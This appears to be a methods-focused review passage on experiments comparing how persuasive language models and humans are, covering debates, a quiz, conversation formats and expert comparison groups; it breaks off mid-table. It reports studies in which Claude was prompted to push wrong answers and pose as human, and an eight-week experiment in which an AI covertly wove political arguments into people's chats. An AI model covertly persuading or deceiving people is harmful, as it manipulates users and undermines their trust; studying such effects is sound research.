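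### Structured debates with GPT-4

A fixed timetable removes much of the variation in length. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used one in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, for an experiment with 900 Americans between December 2023 and April 2024. Every five minutes, their website matched waiting participants with either another participant or GPT-4. It gave each pair a proposition to debate, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, and randomly assigned the participant a side. Participants had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. They rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

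The opponent was either a human or GPT-4, and either did or didn't receive six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each debate used a proposition from one of three sets, grouped by how strongly people tended to feel about them. Together, these variations made 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each.

Because participants argued different sides, the researchers converted the ratings so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent. For participants who argued in favour of the proposition, the converted rating is 6 minus the original. For example, if a participant defended school uniforms and their original rating dropped from 4 to 3, their converted rating would rise from 2 to 3.

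The researchers compared odds instead of averages because they didn't want to assume that all steps on a five-point scale are equally large. The odds are the chance of finishing above a given point on the scale divided by the chance of finishing at or below it. The table compares each type of opponent with a human who had no personal data.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of finishing closer to the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
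|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

An 81% rise in the odds means that fewer than 81% more people changed their minds. If 40% of people would have finished above some point after debating a human, the odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.812 gives 1.21, which corresponds to 55% of people. Salvi and colleagues also report this result as GPT-4 with personal data being more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding ties, which is 1.812/2.812. In a simpler analysis that used averages, the advantage was 0.36 of a step.

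The experiment does not establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive. The table shows a significant result with the data and a non-significant one without, but establishing a difference between the two requires a separate test. The original article reported that difference as significant (p = 0.04), but in September 2026 *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gave the correct p-value as 0.07. The data raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so they may have had no effect or may have doubled the odds. The correction does not change the finding that GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans when it had the data. Much larger experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in 2025 found that personalisation mattered less than training and prompting.

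We also can't tell from this study how far GPT-4 moved anyone compared with no persuasion, because every participant took part in a debate. Opinions tended to move away from the opponent's side in every condition except GPT-4 with personal data. Participants spent ten minutes arguing for their assigned side, and putting an argument into one's own words may strengthen belief in it. The opponent had to work against that tendency, so a positive number in the table may only mean that participants moved away less. The comparison between opponents is still fair because everyone had the same task, but these results aren't comparable with effects from the 2026 experiments, in which persuadees had no side to defend.

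Assigning sides at random could also have weakened the human opponents, who often had to defend a view they didn't hold. The researchers repeated the analysis with only those opponents who agreed with their assigned side. GPT-4 with personal data still had the advantage, at +122.8%, but the interval was wide, from +6.2% to +367.3%. Length doesn't explain GPT-4's advantage, because its prompt limited it to one or two sentences at each stage and the humans wrote longer texts. In the 2026 experiments, the AI wrote more than the debaters, averaging 294 words per reply compared with their 54.

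Salvi and colleagues forbade participants to use AI tools but had no technical barrier against AI-generated or copied text. They read every debate afterwards and replaced 20 in which someone appeared to have used a model or copied from elsewhere. They judged this from typing speed, writing style and a plagiarism checker, so they may have missed some cases. The human opponents were ordinary online workers who earned nothing extra for being persuasive.

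### A quiz with checkable answers

For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 Americans in February 2025 and made 354 of them persuaders. The other 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Of these, 354 chatted with a human persuader, 354 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 180 worked alone as the control group. Both persuaders and quiz takers had a financial incentive to do well.

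For each question, the software secretly told the persuader to steer the quiz taker towards either the correct answer or the wrong one, chosen at random. Some questions tested general knowledge. Others paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether the Incans or the non-existent "Shiamesh" lacked a written language. A third set was about events two weeks ahead, such as whether New York would be warmer than it was that day. Persuaders knew the answers to the factual questions and saw recent trends for the forecasts. The pair chatted for two to three minutes per question, and each was asked to write at least two messages. Everyone earned £5, and £10 bonuses went to the 50 most persuasive humans and the 75 most accurate quiz takers.

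The main outcome was compliance, the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader was promoting.

| Persuader's aim | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuaders | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 (0.8 to 6.1) |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 (5.9 to 14.8) |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 (4.7 to 10.6) |

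The compliance rate overstates the persuasive effect because some people would have chosen the promoted answer anyway. Suppose a quiz taker ignores the persuader and gets 70% of the questions right. They comply on 70% of the questions where the persuader promotes the correct answer and on 30% of those where the persuader promotes the wrong one. With equal numbers of each, their compliance averages 50%, as it would at any level of ability. Measured from that baseline, Claude's effect was about 17.5 points and the humans' about 10. The 7.6-point difference is therefore large relative to the humans' effect.

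The accuracy results are similar, and they include a control group of people who worked alone, who got 70.2% of the questions right. When the persuader promoted correct answers, accuracy rose to 82.4% with Claude and 78.0% with humans. When the persuader promoted wrong answers, it fell to 55.1% with Claude and 62.4% with humans.

Claude's advantage was smaller for correct answers, perhaps because there was less room to improve on 70% than to fall below it. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. When the researchers removed 12 questions that more than 90% of the control group had answered correctly, the gap narrowed to 2.7 points and was no longer significant, though it should have widened if a ceiling had been limiting it. But among the remaining questions, the gap was largest for the hardest ones, which fits the explanation.

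Unlike opinion ratings, the quiz gives people a reason not to agree just to be polite or please the researchers, because accepting a wrong answer reduces their chance of a bonus. But people have little reason to defend a guess about a ship or a river. Liu and colleagues point out that changing one's mind on such questions has few social consequences, so the results may not carry over to beliefs that people care about.

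Claude's influence also faded during the quiz. Compliance with Claude was about 13 points higher than compliance with humans on the first question, but only about 4 points higher by the tenth. Compliance with Claude fell by about 1 point per question, while compliance with humans stayed level. A one-question study would have reported a much larger AI advantage than this one did.

Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude promoted the wrong answer. Compliance fell by 1.6 points per question there, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.5 points when Claude promoted the correct answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to distrust Claude after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. After quiz takers had remained at least 80% confident in a correct answer that Claude argued against, their compliance was 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. With human persuaders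 there was almost no difference. This analysis was exploratory, and people who hold firm once may simply be harder to persuade, but that wouldn't explain why the pattern was absent with human persuaders. Repetition may also have contributed, since another model found more repetitive phrasing in Claude's messages than in the humans'. The decline may be specific to a persuader that lies half the time, so it is weak evidence about a chatbot that a person has found reliable.

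A follow-up tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, on 374 quiz takers, while another 185 took the quiz alone. It compared DeepSeek with the human persuaders from the first study, using only the question types that both studies included. Compliance was 62.6% with DeepSeek and 59.3% with humans, not a significant difference, although DeepSeek was better at promoting wrong answers. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so differences between the groups could have contributed to these results. Compliance with DeepSeek fell from 67.0% to 57.4% after a quiz taker had resisted a wrong answer, much as it had with Claude.

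### Ratings during the conversation

Before-and-after ratings show where a persuadee started and finished, but not how their view changed in between. Suppose two people's ratings both go from 30 to 50. One may have jumped to 70 after the first message and then drifted back, while the other rose by 5 points after each of four messages. Both ratings rose by 20 points overall, but the first conversation might have been more effective if it had stopped earlier.

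*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tracks people's beliefs during conversations with AI, much as political communication researchers have long tracked viewers' reactions continuously during televised debates. On the study's platform, PersuasionTrace, persuadees rate their agreement with a proposition from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after every message from the persuader, and at the end. GPT-5 was the persuader and always argued against the side the persuadee initially leaned toward. The study covers 255 rounds, each with a different person.

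| Group | Rounds |
|---|---|
| Standard debate propositions, in text | 32 |
| A decision in the persuadee's own life, such as leaving a job | 106 |
| Spoken conversation | 24 |
| One proposition about social media, with extra questions on related beliefs | 84 |
| Control, a chat about an unrelated subject | 9 |

The rule about which side to argue makes the control group especially important. As with the tram example, a low first rating is partly due to chance and tends to rise when the person answers again. GPT-5 argued for the proposition whenever the first rating was 50 or below, so this drift would add to its apparent effect. Ratings in a control group would drift in the same way, but nine rounds give only a rough estimate of how much. If changes in rating had a standard deviation of 20 points, the control average would have a margin of error of about 15 points. Ratings in the persuaded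 groups moved significantly more than in the control group, so drift doesn't explain the whole change, but the exact size of the effects is uncertain.

Moore and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to divide the persuadees in the 84 rounds about whether social media are making people stupid into two groups. One group of 44 people moved by only about 4 points on average, and the other 40 people moved by about 44 points, so the overall average of about 23 points describes neither group well. In the second group, most of the change came early, and people then moved partway back towards their original view before settling.

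Ordinary before-and-after scores would also show that some people moved a lot and others barely at all, if researchers published the full distribution and not only the average. The researchers set the algorithm to produce two groups, so the division isn't evidence that there are two distinct kinds of people. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that total movement largely drove the division. The repeated ratings add information about timing. If most people who can be moved respond to the first few messages, then a persuadee who leaves early may not reduce the measured effect by much, and a final rating may understate how far people moved at their peak. The result is still tentative because the study covered only 40 people and one proposition.

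Asking people to rate their opinion after every message might itself change their answers. They could anchor on their previous rating and change it less, or take the repeated question as a hint that the researchers expect a change and adjust it more. They may also think harder about their opinion because they have to keep stating it. Moore and colleagues list repeated questioning as a limitation and suggest that it may lead people to stabilise their answers. That could produce some of the levelling off observed in the study.

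The PersuasionTrace study can't show whether asking for a rating after every message affects the final rating, because it had no comparison group that gave ratings only before and after. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston's earlier finding that asking twice is harmless doesn't cover such frequent questions. A direct test would randomly assign some persuadees to the repeated questions and others to just two, then compare their final ratings. If those ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, the usual 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference would require about 390 people in each group. That is three times the size of the PersuasionTrace study, though adjusting for the first rating would reduce the number.

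### What persuadees know about their partner

Someone in a conversation is likely to form a view about their partner, whereas a reader of a written argument may never wonder who wrote it. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers didn't tell persuadees whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. They didn't ask them to guess afterwards either, because most people took part several times and the question might have affected their later conversations. Liu and colleagues told quiz takers that their partner could be a person or an AI and might or might not be helpful. Salvi and colleagues asked participants to guess at the end, but told them beforehand that their task was to persuade their opponent, not to identify them.

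People often recognise an AI partner even when they aren't told what it is. About three quarters of those who debated GPT-4 recognised it as AI. In the quiz study, 91% recognised Claude, although researchers had prompted it to write casually and make occasional typing errors. But in both studies, about half of those with a human partner also thought they were talking to an AI.

These guesses would distort the comparison if people respond differently to a partner they believe is a machine. Salvi and colleagues found some sign of this. Participants who believed their opponent was an AI system had 37% higher odds of finishing closer to its side (3% to 83%). But they may have guessed "AI" because they found the arguments persuasive, rather than being persuaded because they thought their opponent was an AI.

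To separate the two, researchers can keep the author the same and change only what they tell participants about it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments of this kind by Tomaino and S. Jung. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against the participant's initial view. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

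Tomaino attributes this to how persuadable people think AI is. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. People have little reason to object if they think they can't change the AI's mind, and those who don't object may be more open to what they hear. The persuasion therefore depends partly on how people reply, which a single-message test can't capture.

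Other studies have found that the partner's identity matters less. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that conversations with AI weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised their partner as AI, even though people may see a chatbot as more neutral and less judgemental than a human expert. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Liu and colleagues summarise a 2025 experiment in Hebrew by Havin and colleagues, in which models were as persuasive as humans on controversial topics even when people knew they were talking to AI. None of this evidence suggests that a label will protect people from persuasion by AI. Whether a label makes AI more persuasive, as in Tomaino's experiments, may depend on the subject. People may be readier to drop an argument about morning exercise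 than one about a conspiracy they have believed for years.

In the quiz study, most of Claude's lead probably came from what it wrote rather than from such beliefs. Of Claude's partners, 91% thought they were talking to AI, compared with 51% of the humans' partners, a difference of 40 percentage points. To explain the whole lead of 7.6 points, that belief would have to raise compliance by 19 points (0.4 × 19 = 7.6). Among people with human partners, Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in compliance between those who thought they were talking to AI and those who didn't. With about 160 people in each group, that comparison has a margin of error of about 4 points, and a belief effect of 4 points would account for only 1.6 points of the lead.

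Persuadees' beliefs about who they are talking to also affect how the results apply outside the laboratory. Someone who opens a chatbot app knows they are talking to AI, while the target of a covert influence campaign may be sure they are talking to a person. Experiments that leave persuadees to guess fall somewhere in between. Researchers could cover both situations by randomly assigning the real partner and the stated partner separately, so that some people talk to AI labeled as human and others talk to a human labeled as AI.

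## Messages and conversations compared directly

In the largest experiments comparing the two formats, the same model persuaded people more in a conversation than in one short message. The difference was about 3 points on a 0–100 scale, which made the conversation roughly 50% more persuasive. A smaller study found no clear gain, and a meta-analysis that appears relevant does not measure this difference.

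If a conversation study reports a larger effect than a single-message study, the difference may come from its model, issues or participants. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers have to use the same model and issues, and randomly assign participants drawn from the same pool to read a message or talk with the AI.

### A 200-word message against a conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues compared messages with conversations twice in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, using British adults recruited online. In their first experiment, GPT-4o wrote a 200-word message for 1,503 people and held conversations with 6,686 others. In their third, GPT-4.5 wrote a message for 926 people and held conversations with 2,625 others. Everyone rated a policy stance on three 0–100 scales, explained their view in writing, read the message or had the conversation, and then rated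 the stance again. People in the conversation groups had to complete at least two turns and could continue for up to ten.

| Model | Effect of message | Effect of conversation | Gain from conversation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.05 | 8.80 | 2.94 (1.45 to 4.43) |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 3.60 (2.55 to 4.65) |

The first two columns show persuasive effects in points, relative to a control group. For GPT-4o, they differ by 2.75 points, but the reported gain is 2.94 because the researchers estimated it in a separate regression that excluded the control group.

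The gain from conversation is 52% of the message's effect for GPT-4.5 (3.60/6.9). For GPT-4o, the article gives 41%, but 2.94/6.05 is 49%, and a gain of 41% would require a message effect of about 7.2 points. Even if the message effects were known exactly, the gain could be anywhere from 24% to 73% for GPT-4o and from 37% to 67% for GPT-4.5.

The gain from conversation was 0.7 points larger for GPT-4.5 than for GPT-4o, but the margin of error on that difference is about 1.8 points, and the two experiments used different sets of issues. These results are therefore poor evidence that more advanced models benefit more from conversation.

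The gains were 3.09 and 3.44 points after the researchers filled in the missing final ratings, so dropout doesn't explain the result. But the advantage may be short-lived, since a month later GPT-4o's messages and conversations had nearly equal effects of 3.0 and 3.2 points.

The model had personal information about the participant in about half of the messages and half of the conversations, so personalisation favours neither format. But the software gave each conversation one of eight prompts, most of which described a strategy such as storytelling or presenting evidence, while the prompt for messages only asked for a persuasive text of about 200 words. Some strategies did better than a plain request and others did worse, so it isn't clear which format the difference in prompts helped. Using only the conversations with the plain prompt would remove the problem but discard about seven-eighths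 of the conversations.

The gain also includes any effect of simply chatting with an AI system. A stricter estimate would give each format its own neutral control:

gain = (persuasive conversation − neutral conversation) − (persuasive message − neutral message)

The first experiment had suitable groups for this. GPT-4o chatted with 1,397 people about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs, and 1,125 people read a neutral message. If the neutral chat raised ratings by half a point more than the neutral message, the true gain for GPT-4o would be 2.4 points instead of 2.9.

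Finally, the results apply to people willing to write. To enter the study, participants had to say in a few coherent sentences what they would change about the world, and GPT-4 screened out those who didn't. The people excluded would probably have gained less from a typed conversation than those who stayed.

### A study that found no clear gain

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, expected conversation to help and didn't find that it did. They ran two preregistered experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and the other with 1,819 on the teaching of controversial topics in schools. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's initial position, in one of four ways:

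- a generic message
- a message tailored to the participant's traits and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it drew out the participant's own reasons for changing their mind and offered no new arguments

The researchers predicted that persuasive effects would increase in that order. They reasoned from the elaboration likelihood model that people who have to reply will think harder about the arguments. But the two kinds of message and the direct conversation all had similar effects. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no significant effect. The other average effects ranged from about 2.5 to 4 points.

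This conflicts with the *Levers* result less than it seems to. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they would probably have noticed a gain of 3 points. But if their generic message moved opinion by 3 points, a 50% gain would add only 1.5 points, at the edge of what they could detect. Their data are therefore evidence against a 3-point gain in every setting, but only weak evidence against a 50% gain. They note that any differences they missed would have to be small and in the same direction in both experiments.

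Their conversations may also have given people less information than those in *Levers*. Participants spent between a few seconds and a few minutes on the persuasive material, while the *Levers* conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The main arguments also barely differed between formats. The researchers had GPT-4o summarise in one sentence the main argument each participant met, then mapped the summaries by meaning, and those from all four groups overlapped heavily. If conversations persuade by supplying additional arguments, these offered few. However, a one-sentence summary leaves out how many facts supported the argument, so the conversations could still have contained more information than the messages.

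Conversation had an advantage on one secondary outcome, how much people saw their opponents as reasonable and worthy of respect. This rose significantly in both conversation groups on the schools question, and in no other group on either issue. Argyle and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 often argued for tolerance when discussing schools. If so, the increase came from what GPT-4 argued as well as from the format.

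### What the meta-analysis compares

Hölbling and colleagues pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans (g = 0.02, interval −0.05 to 0.09). Relative to humans, AI did slightly worse in single messages than in conversations, but the difference was not significant (−0.05, interval −0.20 to 0.10).

This isn't evidence that a model gains nothing by conversing. Write M for the effect of a message and C for the effect of a conversation. The meta-analysis estimates how AI's lead over humans changes with the format:

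(C for AI − C for humans) − (M for AI − M for humans)

The same quantity can be rearranged as

(C for AI − M for AI) − (C for humans − M for humans)

which is the gain AI makes by conversing minus the gain humans make. Suppose that AI and human persuaders both move opinion by 6 points with a message and by 9 points in a conversation. AI's lead is zero in both formats, so the meta-analysis would find no effect of format, although conversation made both kinds of persuader half as persuasive again.

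The human side of a comparison wasn't always a conversation, either. Two of the 12 estimates came from an earlier study by Chen, Kalla and others, who report that the human side of their minimum wage test was a campaign advertisement lasting 30 to 60 seconds. Hölbling and colleagues classed the study as interactive because its chatbot was interactive.

They also fitted an equation that included the model, subject and format together, and in it single messages did much worse than conversations, by 0.49 (0.22 to 0.77). The researchers warn that with so few studies the equation may be fitting noise. The effect of format is also hard to separate from those of model and subject. In their list of studies, every test of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used single messages, and every test of Claude used conversations. GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its messages were about health and its conversations about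 politics. No two estimates share a model and a subject but differ in format, so the 0.49 depends on the assumption that the effects of all three add up. The paper is also inconsistent about how many estimates used each format, giving seven single-message and five interactive in one place, and eight and four in another.

### What a conversation adds

The *Levers* experiments show that conversations were more persuasive than a short message, but not which feature of the conversations was responsible. GPT-4o sent an average of nine messages per conversation and GPT-4.5 about seven, whereas a 200-word message takes about a minute to read. People in conversation read more words and saw more factual claims, which the same researchers link to persuasion. They also got answers to their objections, wrote several messages themselves, and had to read closely enough to reply, while people given a message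 could skim it.

An experiment by Costello and colleagues, described in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), offers some evidence on the value of answering objections. People explained why they believed a conspiracy theory, a chatbot responded to those reasons, and their belief fell by a large and lasting amount. A static fact-check can't respond to a reader's own reasons. But such a conversation also supplies a lot of evidence, and comparing it with an unrelated chat wouldn't separate the effect of that evidence from the effect of answering people's reasons.

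Participants' own writing seems less important. Everyone in the *Levers* experiments explained their view in writing before the persuasion began, yet those who then only read a message moved less than those who had a conversation. The motivational interview by Argyle and colleagues relied almost entirely on what participants wrote, and it tended to be the least persuasive of the four approaches. Writing might still help when combined with good arguments.

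To separate these influences properly, researchers could build up from a message to a conversation in steps.

| Persuadees receive | What this adds to the row above |
|---|---|
| A 200-word message | |
| A text as long as a conversation, with the same claims | Length and information |
| The transcript of another person's conversation | Dialogue, with someone else's objections answered |
| A conversation with scripted replies | Taking turns and writing |
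| An ordinary conversation | Replies to what this person wrote |

The differences between neighbouring rows add up to the total gain from conversation. For example, if the long text in the second row persuaded people as much as the conversation in the last row, length and information would be enough to explain the gain, and a campaign could get the same result from a longer leaflet.

A length-matched text would have to be much longer than 200 words. In two experiments by Chen and colleagues, the chatbot wrote a median of 614 and 757 words per conversation, while the participant wrote 68. Researchers could have a model rewrite each finished conversation as an essay, which would keep the claims the same, but getting people to read it would be difficult. If many of them skim, the essay will be less persuasive for a reason unrelated to its content, so the researchers should at least record reading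 times.

Each reader of a transcript sees exactly what the persuader wrote to someone else. Researchers would want to match readers to people who began with a similar opinion, since a reader who supports a policy may not care about an opponent's objections. The original persuadee's reactions can also be persuasive. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment designed to make people conform to another listener's reaction. Its 480 Japanese participants took part in a five-turn persuasive dialogue alongside a second listener played by a model, and in two of the four conditions that listener accepted the argument on its third turn. A study that uses a transcript in which the persuadee gives way therefore tests the effect of that reaction as well as the persuader's words. Ending the transcript before the persuadee gives way would help, but it would also remove some of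 the arguments.

Scripted replies are the same whatever the persuadee types. A persuadee who asks about cost and receives a paragraph about fairness may become annoyed and resist the argument. The comparison in the last row would then overstate the benefit of responsive replies, because part of the difference would come from the harm done by irrelevant ones. Researchers could reduce this problem by writing scripts that cover the most common objections in a natural order.

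Researchers can also fix the number of turns. Argyle and colleagues used six and the Japanese experiment used five, but because each tested only one length, neither could measure the effect of an extra turn.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested the conditions in the first and last rows of the table. Argyle and colleagues tested the same two, with a fixed number of turns and similar arguments. Neither team tested the conditions in between, which would be difficult because of the number of people required. The margin of error in the GPT-4.5 comparison implies that final ratings had a standard deviation of about 14 points after adjustment for first ratings. With that spread, a study needs about 240 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3.6-point gain. If the four steps contributed equally, each would add only 0.9 points, and detecting one would take about 3,900 people per group. The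 five groups together would need more than 19,000 people, about as many as took part in the entire third *Levers* experiment.

### Choosing a format

For most practical purposes, a test should use the format people will encounter, such as a single message for an email or leaflet, or a conversation for a chatbot that voters consult about a policy or an account that argues with people online. Developers who want to know how persuasive a model could become should also test conversations, since a single-message test would have missed about a third of GPT-4.5's effect.

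A campaign choosing between a message and a conversation has to consider how many people each will reach. GPT-4.5's message had about two-thirds of the effect of its conversation (6.9/10.5), in roughly a ninth of the time. The conversation is therefore the better choice only if at least two-thirds as many people take part in it as would read the message. If 5% of the people on a mailing list read an email and 1% accept an invitation to chat, the email shifts the average person on the list by 0.35 points and the chat by 0.11. This assumes that the two groups are equally persuadable, but either may be easier to persuade than the other.

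Some experiments compare complete campaign tools. Chen and colleagues compared chatbot conversations with a video of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. The chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. The persuader, the medium and the length all differed, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of conversation, but this is the comparison a campaign needs when deciding whether to pay for a chatbot or an advertisement.

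The effect of a survey conversation can be a poor guide to the effect of other kinds of conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which an AI system worked arguments about universal basic income into people's chats when an opening arose. The researchers compared this with open persuasion in one survey conversation, which they call "single-shot" although it was not a single message. The survey conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations against people's initial views. It also left people 0.31 standard deviations (0.24 to 0.37) further in the intended direction than the eight weeks of hidden persuasion did. One explanation the researchers offer is that people seldom ran into a persuasive conversation during those weeks. A survey conversation, by contrast, guarantees that people spend several minutes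 on the subject.

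## How the skill of the human comparison group changes the result

Whether AI is more persuasive than humans depends on which humans the researchers recruit. In experiments first released as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI moved opinions nearly three times as far as random online workers did, but only about one and a half times as far as elite debaters did. In studies of professionals' written messages, the result also depends on who wrote the human text and under what conditions.

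### Messages written by professionals

An early comparison with professional writing seemed to favour AI. *Working with AI to persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared ten Covid-19 vaccination messages by GPT-3 with ten social media posts by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Each of 852 people rated one of the twenty. Readers thought GPT-3's messages were more effective and made stronger arguments, and reported more favourable attitudes to vaccination after reading them. The gap in attitudes was widest among unvaccinated readers, who averaged 0.50 after a GPT-3 message and −0.39 after a CDC post on a nine-point scale centred on zero.

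However, only 22 of GPT-3's 92 outputs were usable without editing, and the researchers chose ten to represent its best output. They assumed the CDC's posts were all of professional quality and didn't filter them in the same way. The experiment therefore compared a model plus a human editor with an agency's routine output. It also had no control group, so it can't show whether either set of messages improved anyone's attitude.

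Health agencies also publish longer material, which may be harder to beat. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom whose children, to the parents' knowledge, had not had the HPV vaccine. Some read their government's information about the vaccine, some chatted with GPT-4o for at least three minutes, and the rest did neither. The government text raised parents' stated likelihood of vaccinating by 0.53 standard deviations (0.36 to 0.70). GPT-4o raised it by 0.48 (0.30 to 0.65) in its usual style and by 0.33 (0.17 to 0.49) when limited to three sentences per message.

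GPT-4o is a much stronger model than GPT-3, and the researchers told it each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, yet it had no advantage over the government text. That text was about 600 words long, roughly ten times the length of the CDC posts in the earlier study. But the two studies also differ in vaccine, format and outcome, so length may not explain the different results. Parents also had to keep the government text on screen for three minutes, and 98% said they read it carefully, so it got more attention than a leaflet in a waiting room would.

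### Political consultants

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with eight political consultants, who write persuasive text for a living. Both wrote about three polarising claims: that American elections are mostly rigged, that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration, and that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics. The consultants wrote three messages for and three against each claim, 18 in all. GPT-4 wrote messages of about the same length, either with no assigned identity or while playing a partisan Democrat or Republican.

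The 4,955 participants, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, read one message on each issue or none, then rated their support for the claims. The researchers expected GPT-4 to be more persuasive when it played a supporter of the reader's own party, but on average this made no significant difference. The table shows how many more points GPT-4 moved readers than the consultants did.

| Position argued | GPT-4 without a role | GPT-4 playing the reader's party |
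|---|---|---|
| Elections are rigged | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Deportations are a good solution | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| Vaccine mandates are not a good response | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Elections are not rigged | 0.9 | −1.6 |
| Deportations are not a good solution | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Vaccine mandates are a good response | 1.5 | 1.2 |

GPT-4 had a statistically significant lead on all three conservative positions (the top half of the table) and on none of the liberal ones. When it role-played as a member of the reader's party, its lead averaged 5.8 points on the conservative positions and −0.5 on the liberal ones, so the overall average of 2.7 points isn't representative of either group.

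All eight consultants were Democrats, because the researchers had trouble recruiting conservatives. The consultants may have put less effort into arguing for positions they rejected, although their conservative messages were about as long as their liberal ones. Or they may have tried equally hard and been worse at it. In either case, GPT-4 outperformed liberals arguing against their own views on the conservative positions, and conservative consultants might have done better.

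GPT-4 roughly matched the consultants on the liberal positions, which are a fairer test. But that comparison includes only nine messages by the consultants. If messages vary in strength as much as they did in the 720-message study described earlier, the consultants' average has a margin of error of at least 2.2 points, however many people read the messages.

Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that consultants may be more used to writing slogans or speeches than messages of 8 to 12 sentences, and may normally work in groups for weeks. The experiment therefore tested short texts by individual consultants, and a consulting firm may be able to produce much more persuasive work.

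### Campaign advertisements

An advertisement is a finished product, so it avoids some of these problems. The chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested in 2025 were more persuasive than an immigration advertisement. Their earlier study, which used Claude 3.5, found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion.

The team planned a second comparison, with an advertisement against raising the minimum wage, but a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead. The researchers therefore used the advertisement's effect from their earlier study, where it had shifted the share of people on its side by 9.7 percentage points. Reweighting that result to match the new sample reduced it to 5.9 points. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, so their lead is 3.9 points over the original figure and 7.7 over the reweighted one. It is surprising that reweighting nearly doubled the lead,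 because the two samples differed only slightly on the ten characteristics the researchers compared. Showing the advertisement and the chatbots to people from the same sample, as the team did for immigration, makes this adjustment unnecessary.

### Five groups of human persuaders

In the 2026 experiments, several kinds of human persuader held live conversations on the same ten British policy stances. The 132 random laypeople were online workers from a sample representative of the UK population. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

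The researchers selected laypeople through a four-round tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 online workers tried to persuade a separate pool of 2,634 people in 9,475 conversations. The workers with the highest estimated persuasiveness advanced in each round. The researchers invited about the top tenth to compete against AI, and 87 took part.

The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. On average, the 56 had competed for 8.9 years. The researchers chose debaters because fact-dense argument had proved effective in earlier experiments, and debaters train to produce it quickly. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching.

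| Group | Hourly pay | Bonuses | Notice | Paid preparation | Live practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | £10 for the top 10% | None | None | None |
| Selected laypeople | £24 | Top prizes, plus about £8 per conversation | 4 days | None | 13 conversations |
| Canvassers | £140 | Top prizes | 7 days | None | None |
| Elite debaters | £30 | Top prizes, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days | 8 hours | 5 conversations |
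| Coached debaters | £30 | Top prizes, plus about £10 per conversation | About 6 weeks | 16 hours | 25 conversations |

The four best persuaders in a group won the top prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. The last row gives totals across both experiments in which the debaters took part. The debaters voted on which policy stances they could argue most persuasively, and all the other groups had to argue the same stances.

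The next table shows each group's persuasive effect relative to the neutral chat, and AI's lead over the group, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Group | Persuasive effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
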